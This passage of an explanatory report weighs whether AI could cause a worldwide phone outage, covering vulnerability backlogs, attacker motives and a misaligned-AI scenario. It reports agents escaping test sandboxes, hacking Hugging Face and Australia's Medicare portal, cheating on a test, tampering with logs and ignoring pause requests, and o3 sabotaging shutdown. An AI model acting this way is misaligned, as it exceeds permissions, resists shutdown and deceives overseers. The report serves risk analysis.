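By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck, cited by the French technology site Clubic, attributes most of the increase to AI. It says attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, roughly the same share as before.

Although the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady, the number exploited has roughly doubled along with the total. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of the 2025 total. The number exploited may rise further as attackers get to recently disclosed flaws.

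Even so, a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more harm. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos found had existed for 27 years. Recording it added one to the total for 2026, but also allowed the developers to remove it. Many of the other newly recorded flaws are in programs that few people use, or can be exploited only under rare conditions. Exploited flaws also differ in how much damage they do. WannaCry disrupted hospitals with one exploit, while hundreds of other exploits have been useful only for breaking into a particular company.

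Counting incidents is a more direct measure, though not a very good one. Clients of the insurance firm Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026). The later period included the PHP2Shell alarm, when companies were looking unusually hard for intruders, so some of the rise may reflect better detection.

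Repairs have fallen far behind discoveries. In November, Infosecurity Magazine described VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a fix. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers don't always announce a repair, so the true figure may be higher.

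Faster discovery can make this backlog worse. If a project receives 100 valid reports a week and fixes 40 of the flaws, its backlog grows by 60 a week. If AI doubles the number of reports and the project still fixes 40, the backlog grows by 160. Until a flaw is fixed, somebody can also leak or steal the report describing it. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is getting more reports while its number of contributors stays about the same.

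AI can write patches too. OpenAI's June 2026 article *Daybreak* says the company has used its models to generate fixes for critical flaws in browsers, network infrastructure and operating systems. But writing the code was only part of the difficulty for PHP's developers, who also had to choose between repairs that would each cause trouble for someone, and then get millions of people to install the one they chose.

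### The outages of November 2026

Three weeks after the PHP patch, a run of failures at large American organisations led many people to suspect a cyberattack.

| Date | Organisation | Effect | Stated cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 November | Microsoft | Outlook email and other services failed | New servers, and a bug that had gone unnoticed since July |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | No US flights could take off for about four and a half hours | Work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded an older system with data |
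| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Delays to online transactions, including at other banks | A "software bug" |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Delays to about 150 flights | A "technology issue" unrelated to security |
| 17 November | Apple | Trouble with Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store for some users | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Customers could not sign in to its website and app | A technical issue |
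| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network slowed down | Routine maintenance |

The FAA failure did the most damage. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights between Friday and Sunday, according to Newsday's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026).

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that each had a different cause. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that nothing connected the events, but added that an unnamed technical expert believed AI was responsible.

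Officials and some outside experts suspect that AI contributed indirectly to the recent outages by exposing so many flaws in October that organisations rushed to change their systems and broke things in the process. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the flaws had put "enormous pressure" on companies and governments to make repairs. Arun Sundararajan of New York University, quoted in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), said the ability to find flaws had improved dramatically, but the ability to fix them had not improved as much.

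His colleague Vasant Dhar told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages. The table supports his complaint. The NSA slowdown is the only incident that an official publicly blamed on a security patch, when Clayton attributed it to the PHP repairs. The FAA was replacing cables, which is unrelated to any newly found flaw. JPMorgan, United and Marriott gave too little detail for outsiders to judge the cause. The Washington Sun reported that the NSA and Wall Street executives had privately told members of Congress about flaws found with AI, and that the fixes had overwhelmed systems, but Reuters could not confirm this.

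Senator Josh Hawley said that if the failures were a coincidence, it was the greatest in history. How surprising they are depends on what counts as an outage. If a failure as serious as the FAA's happened on one weekday in ten, the chance of four in a row would be one in 10,000, and such a run would come up about once in 40 years. If smaller troubles like Marriott's also count, and one happens on a third of weekdays, a run of four would come up about three times a year. After the flights stopped, journalists were reporting problems that would normally have got little attention.

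Staff cuts may also have contributed. The FAA and United had lost employees, and Microsoft had recently offered buyouts to a quarter of its workforce, but nobody has shown that staff cuts caused any of the outages.

If the patching explanation is even partly right, AI can make outages more frequent without any attacker. These outages would be milder than the one in the claim, because nobody would be trying to prolong them. None of the organisations in the table was a phone operator.

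### Why AI may favour attackers

For years, attackers had to choose between breaking into a few valuable targets by hand and sending the same simple attack to everybody. Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI removes the need to choose, because it can prepare a separate attack for each of thousands of targets. These attacks can be profitable even if they rarely succeed. If an attempt costs $2 and works once in 1,000 tries, each success costs $2,000, and the attacker still profits if the average victim pays $50,000.

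That arithmetic works for theft and extortion but applies poorly to a shutdown. Zhuo and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who wants money. An attack that succeeds once in 1,000 tries could make a criminal rich while leaving 99.9% of phones working. Disabling most of the world's phones requires a high success rate as well as a low cost.

Time is a more serious problem for defenders. Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that attackers have similar tools, so they will often find the same flaws and can use them before patches reach most machines. There is good evidence that separate groups find the same flaws. Several teams found the PHP flaws, and maintainers of other projects report that researchers using AI keep sending them the same discoveries. Companies can restrict their own models, but Rescorla notes that attackers can also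 use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without those restrictions. The University of Toronto's experimental worm used an open-weight model.

### Why AI may favour defenders

The software's maker can search for flaws before attackers do, with the complete source code and without having to hide. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, did this with early access to Mythos and found 271 vulnerabilities. Each fix protects every browser that installs it, and an attacker who wanted to use that flaw has to find another.

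Bobby Holley of Mozilla concludes from this that flaws are finite and defenders can eventually find nearly all of them. Rescorla accepts that this may happen in the end but expects attackers to stay ahead in the short term. He considers Mozilla a poor guide to other projects because it had the model before attackers did.

Duplicate reports offer a rough way to test Holley's idea. Biologists estimate the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For flaws, if one team finds n₁, another finds n₂, and m are the same, the estimated total is

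N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

If two teams each find 50 flaws in the same software and 25 are the same, there are about 100 in all, and about 25 remain undiscovered. If only five are the same, there are about 500, and the teams have missed about 405. Frequent duplicates therefore suggest that most of the flaws have been found, which is good for defenders in the long run. They also mean that an attacker is likely to know about any flaw still waiting for a patch. The estimate is probably too low when the teams use similar models, because they will miss the same difficult flaws, which a better model may find next year.

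Defenders can also replace weak code instead of repairing it flaw by flaw. Engineers used an Anthropic model to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in Rust, a safer language, in less than two weeks. Such projects used to be too expensive for most organisations. Rescorla cautions that people can't easily review so much new code, and it is too early to say how secure the results are.

The argument that AI favours defenders is fairly strong for phones, because Apple and Google have the best models, large security teams and a direct way to update recent devices. It is much weaker for software that nobody maintains or that its owners cannot easily stop for repairs. The balance between attackers and defenders therefore varies more between systems than one would expect from the general argument.

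### Where patches arrive last

Browsers and large cloud services usually get fixes fastest, because one company controls both the software and its updates. Old phones, small organisations' servers and copies of free software inside other products get them much later, and some never do. Rescorla adds hospitals, transport, power and water to the slower group, where many operators have little money or staff for security. Engineers in a power station or factory may have to wait months for a planned shutdown to install a fix.

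Even security equipment can go unpatched for a long time. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had completely fixed only about 54% of the known, exploited flaws in their firewalls and remote-access equipment during the year, and that the median repair took 32 days. If an AI system could write an exploit in a day, an organisation that took the median time to patch would be exposed for about a month.

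Phone operators have the same difficulty, with the added risk that a bad patch could cut off millions of customers. In February 2025 hackers used a flaw in Cisco network equipment to enter three devices at a Canadian telecommunications company. Cisco had released a fix 16 months earlier, in October 2023, but the company had not installed it. Canadian and American officials attributed the break-in to Salt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese government. The hackers copied the settings of all three devices and changed those of at least one to collect traffic.

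## Whether anyone, or any AI system, would cause such an outage

The hackers who broke into the Canadian telecommunications company could probably have disabled some of its equipment, but they chose to spy. Intruders usually gain more from a working network than from a disabled one, so the claim's seventh premise requires a motive as well as the ability. Either someone has to direct an AI system to cause the outage, or the system has to cause it in pursuit of its own goal or by accident.

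### Criminals

A phone company that can't connect calls loses money every hour and comes under pressure from its government to restore service, which makes it a good target for extortion. A worldwide outage would be much less useful to an extortion gang, which needs a victim who can negotiate and pay, and then somewhere to spend the money. The gang could bet on falling share prices instead, but exchanges would probably suspend trading before it could collect.

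In May 2021 a ransomware group called DarkSide attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut its pipeline for several days as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. DarkSide said it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. Soon afterwards it said it had lost its servers and was closing, and American investigators recovered about half the value of the ransom. Other gangs had good reason to avoid that much attention. But criminals can also cause a larger outage than they planned, as happened here, because victims may shut down systems that the attackers never touched.

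### States

A government at war has a better reason to cause such an outage, since cutting off an enemy's phones hampers both its army and its economy. The attacks on Viasat's modems and on Kyivstar both served Russia's war against Ukraine. But Russia also had some reason to keep Ukraine's mobile networks running, because Russian soldiers in Ukraine often made calls over them in 2022.

A state that caused a worldwide outage would stop its own payments and ports, harm neutral countries, invite retaliation, and end any spying it was doing through the same networks. States often choose something milder. According to the Cato Institute, American cyber operations against North Korean missile tests did not stop the weapons programme but showed what the United States could do while avoiding escalation.

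North Korea's government raises money by stealing cryptocurrency, so it needs other countries' networks to work. According to the FBI, it stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The country otherwise seems to have less to lose from an outage, because few of its people can use the internet.

A state is more likely to cause an international outage by losing control of an attack on one country than by intending one. This happened with NotPetya, Russia's attack on Ukraine, which spread to other countries and even reached companies in Russia.

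### People who want destruction

A few people would want such an outage because of the damage it would do. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader predicted the end of the world, killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Five years later, Japanese police found that computer companies linked to the cult had written software for dozens of businesses and government agencies, some of which did not know who had done the work. No sabotage came to light, and by then the cult's leaders were in prison or on trial. But the cult had obtained the kind of supplier access that spies later used in the SolarWinds attack.

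Such groups are rare, and most have neither Aum's money nor its trained scientists. AI matters more for them than for states, which can already hire good hackers. A small group with an open-weight model would not have to recruit experts who might refuse or inform the police. It would still need access to the systems that phones depend on, which a model can't provide just by writing good code.

### Speed, intensity and control

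Even an attacker with a motive may be unable to get everything the plan requires. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 article on why cyberattacks achieve less than many experts expect, argues that covert operations involve a trade-off between three things:

- Speed is how soon an operation has an effect, counted from its start.
- Intensity combines how badly the operation harms each target with how many targets it affects.
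- Control covers both the systems the attacker has entered and the consequences of manipulating them.

Improving a cyberattack's speed, the intensity of its effects or the attacker's control over it tends to make the other two worse, and an attacker can maximise no more than two. This is because the attacker has to stay hidden until the operation takes effect, since a victim who discovers the intruder can remove the malicious software and patch the flaw. Studying a system carefully takes time, while hurrying leads to mistakes. Each additional target also gives somebody another chance to notice. An antivirus company in Belarus found Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, in 2010 because it had spread far beyond the plant.

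Small chances of discovery add up across many operators. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has to hide inside 300 phone operators until everything is ready, and that each has an independent 1% chance of finding the intruder. The attacker would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of staying hidden from all of them. If AI cut the chance of discovery at each operator to 0.1%, the attacker's chance of staying hidden would rise to about 74%. If hasty AI agents instead doubled the chance of discovery to 2%, the attacker's chance would fall to about 0.2%. One discovery would warn the other 299 operators but not necessarily protect them.

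AI clearly helps with speed. In a shorter account for Lawfare, Maschmeyer writes that attackers need time to learn how a system works and find its vulnerabilities. A researcher did that work in about an hour with Java4Shell. But some of the delay has other causes. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency, and so takes weeks or months over operations that could help within hours. A better model would not by itself change those habits, but a small group or an AI system acting alone would not have them.

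Healey (2022) objected that the theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that the trade-off is unavoidable because cyber operations rely on secrecy, and that these operations become less effective as an attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

That reply applies to a state that wants a particular political result. It applies less well to somebody who wants as much damage as possible, because that person would not mind if an attack spread further than planned. The trade-off is therefore weakest for the attackers who care least about limiting the damage. They would still need enough control to keep a worm from disabling its hosts before it could spread from them.

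### The argument about a misaligned AI system

In the version of the claim without a human attacker, the AI system has its own reason to cause the outage. The argument for this version has three premises.

1. The system has goals that human control would frustrate.
2. Disrupting communications would help it achieve them.
3. It can act before people stop it.

The first premise does not require hostility. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. A 2025 experiment gives this some support. Palisade Research told OpenAI's model o3 to allow itself to be shut down, but the model sabotaged the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs. This is evidence of a tendency in an artificial test, but much weaker evidence that a model has a lasting goal it would pursue for weeks against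 opposition.

The second premise depends on where the system is running. If it runs in one data centre, the staff there can disconnect it without needing phones. If copies are running in 50 data centres across a dozen countries, people have to find them all and agree to switch them off, and losing their phones would slow them down considerably. But an outage is also very conspicuous, so a system that nobody suspects would usually do better not to cause one.

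The third premise requires the most ability from the AI system. It would have to gain access to phones or operators around the world, prepare the attack, and carry it out before its developer or anyone else noticed.

Critics object that an AI system that caused such an outage would damage infrastructure it depends on. It runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling, network connections and people to replace broken parts. This is a strong objection to the idea that a misaligned system would bring down the power grid or the whole internet. It is weaker for phones alone, because a flaw that crashed every phone's baseband would leave data centres running. They could keep running until they needed a repair that depended on phoning for parts or a crew, which might not happen for days or weeks.

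An AI system could disrupt services selectively, cutting off the people who might stop it while protecting the services it needs. This would require precise control, worldwide intensity, and enough speed to act before anyone intervened. Maschmeyer argues that an attacker can't have all three together. A sufficiently capable system might escape this trade-off, but it would need abilities well beyond those of any system tested so far.

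Another reply is that the system could wait until it had secured its own supply of power and hardware. The University of Toronto's experimental worm did this on a small scale by running its model on computers it had captured, although those computers still depended on other people's electricity. A lasting supply would require power stations, spare chips and either robots or willing people to maintain them. Acquiring all that would take a long time and leave many traces. A system that had done so would also have less need for an outage, since it would already be hard for people to switch off.

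The argument is coherent, but its premises are in tension. Disrupting phones helps an AI system most once it has spread widely, but spreading widely gives people more chances to discover it before it causes an outage.

### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside systems that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-documented case. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it uses for public products. It ran the agents on isolated computers to keep them off the internet, but they got around these restrictions through a shared internal service, which they also used to leave messages for one another. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

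The agents were looking for a way to pass the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already obtained the final answers by cheating, but they had read that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the extra days of hacking did not improve their scores.

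OpenAI gave outside researchers access to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked at the company for six days to produce *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then worked for days on getting the scoring program to accept the results, and tried to tamper with logs.

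The agents were also hard to stop at first. The Decoder reports that they carried out about 17,600 automated actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days, and that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

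This somewhat supports the third premise of the misalignment argument, because a developer failed for days to notice what its own agents were doing. But the agents did not stay hidden. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day its security alert led to an investigation. The agents also interfered with each other, and some ignored requests to pause.

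In a second case, an OpenAI agent had a more ordinary task, researching public spending on medicines. In June 2026 it got past repeated blocks on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. It also wrote files to an internal server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. According to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), it did not reach anybody's medical records, and the prime minister said there were no "broader compromises".

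The Australian government did not learn of the breach for almost three months. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said the access had happened during internal training and evaluation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

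The Medicare breach did little damage, but it is more worrying than the July test in one respect. The agents in that test had instructions to exploit software, so attacking the wrong software was a small departure from their task. The Medicare agent only had to find information, yet it treated a security barrier as an obstacle to get past.

### What the agents intended

Neither case involved an attempt to cut off communications, and nobody has reported that the agents wanted to harm the organisations they entered. OpenAI attributes the July incident to four patterns, none of which requires a plan to escape human control: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

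The agents' written reasoning does rule out the innocent explanation that they never considered whether the attack was allowed. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal of finding a solution. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This looks like a small example of what Omohundro predicted, since access helps with many goals. But the agents' goal was still to pass a test, which gave them no reason to disable anybody's phone.

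*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes experiments that could settle more of this. For example, researchers could tell the model that they will watch it closely during the test. If it then misbehaves less, that is evidence that it can tell which actions they do not want. The post also asks how far the model would go to be able to report success. It notes that Anthropic's model Claude also hacked outside companies during security tests, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI.

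### An outage by mistake

An agent can cause an outage without having a reason to, as a side effect of doing something else. This happened on a small scale on 4 July, when the agents used OpenAI's shared internal service so heavily that it became unavailable. OpenAI had rebuilt the service by 8 July, and the agents found new ways to misuse it the same day.

That persistence matters for the fifth premise, that repair is slow. An agent that keeps looking for a way around each repair would prolong an outage much as a returning attacker would, even if its goal had nothing to do with the service.

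Such a mistake could affect many countries only if the agent had access to something that changes many machines at once, such as an update server or a cloud provider's settings. Companies are starting to give agents this kind of access. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI coding tool at Amazon had deleted and rebuilt part of a system in December 2025, interrupting one cloud service for 13 hours. Amazon said the cause was an employee's excessive permissions, and that the interruption affected only a cost-tracking service in one region.

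Developers don't want such an outage, an AI agent has nothing to gain from one, and staged releases and limited permissions can contain a mistake. But people with the same kind of access as an agent have already caused some of the widest outages on record by mistake. An accidental outage caused by an agent is therefore more plausible than a deliberate worldwide attack, though engineers could probably end the accidental one sooner, provided they could switch the agent off.

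### Where AI companies set the danger line

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. The companies revise these frameworks often, and their 2025 versions treated hacking quite differently.

| Framework | Threshold for hacking ability |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
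| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No formal threshold; the company listed hacking as an ability to keep studying |

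OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to the ability the claim requires. Its High level covers dangers that are much more ordinary, such as a model that lets one criminal do the work of fifty. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by likely harm. This is closer to what the public cares about but harder to measure, because harm depends on defenders as well as the model. A company can act without a formal threshold, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos, but outsiders then have less basis for holding it to account.

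None of these definitions covers how many systems share a flaw or how long repairs would take. If no suitable flaw existed, a model could cross every threshold in the table and be unable to cause a worldwide phone outage. A weaker model could still cause a large accident through access somebody had given it.

Another weakness is the timing of safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires them before release for models at the High level, but requires them during development only for models at the Critical level. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for release. OpenAI has since announced stricter rules for models throughout development and tighter limits on their internet access.

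### What 272 experts expected

In July 2026 Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* gave a one-in-five chance that AI would, within five years, either acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". The figure came from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland and published in June.

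The researchers recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and questioned them in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the participants saw the group's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own. Each person rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 84 people rated the category that includes cyberattacks.

The category covered using AI "to develop cyber weapons", to develop or improve other weapons, including biological and nuclear ones, or to cause mass harm with weapons. Participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones.

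On average, the experts estimated a 21% chance of catastrophe without new measures (95% confidence interval: 15.1% to 27.5%) and a 12% chance with them. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, a separate category, the estimates were 21.5% and 12%. For AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes, they were about 17% and 9%.

The versions of the claim about phones fall at different levels of the severity scale. A nationwide internet blackout counted as "severe", one level below the top. The collapse of infrastructure across a continent or the world counted as "catastrophic", as did more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A cyberattack about ten times as costly as NotPetya could therefore count as catastrophic even if nobody died, although the opening sentence of the Axios article mentions only deaths.

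If the 21% figure is right, the chance that people will use AI to cause a worldwide phone outage by 2030 is at most 21%, because such an attack is only one of many events in the category. We can't tell from the survey how much lower it is. The confidence interval doesn't help, because it measures how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

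The experts may have been too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The survey's format may also have raised the numbers. A person with no opinion who divided the points evenly would have put 20 on catastrophe, almost the same as the experts' average. The experts put more weight on the upper levels than an even split would, so they were not simply guessing. But even with new measures, they gave each of the 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, which is hard to take literally.

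The experts' comparisons between risks are more useful than their probability estimates. When all participants chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. They also expected practical measures to cut the chance of catastrophe in that category by nearly half. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most systems for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That is a fair reason to spend money on prevention even if the true figure is several times lower. The experts answered before Mythos and the agent incidents of 2026, so they might answer differently now.
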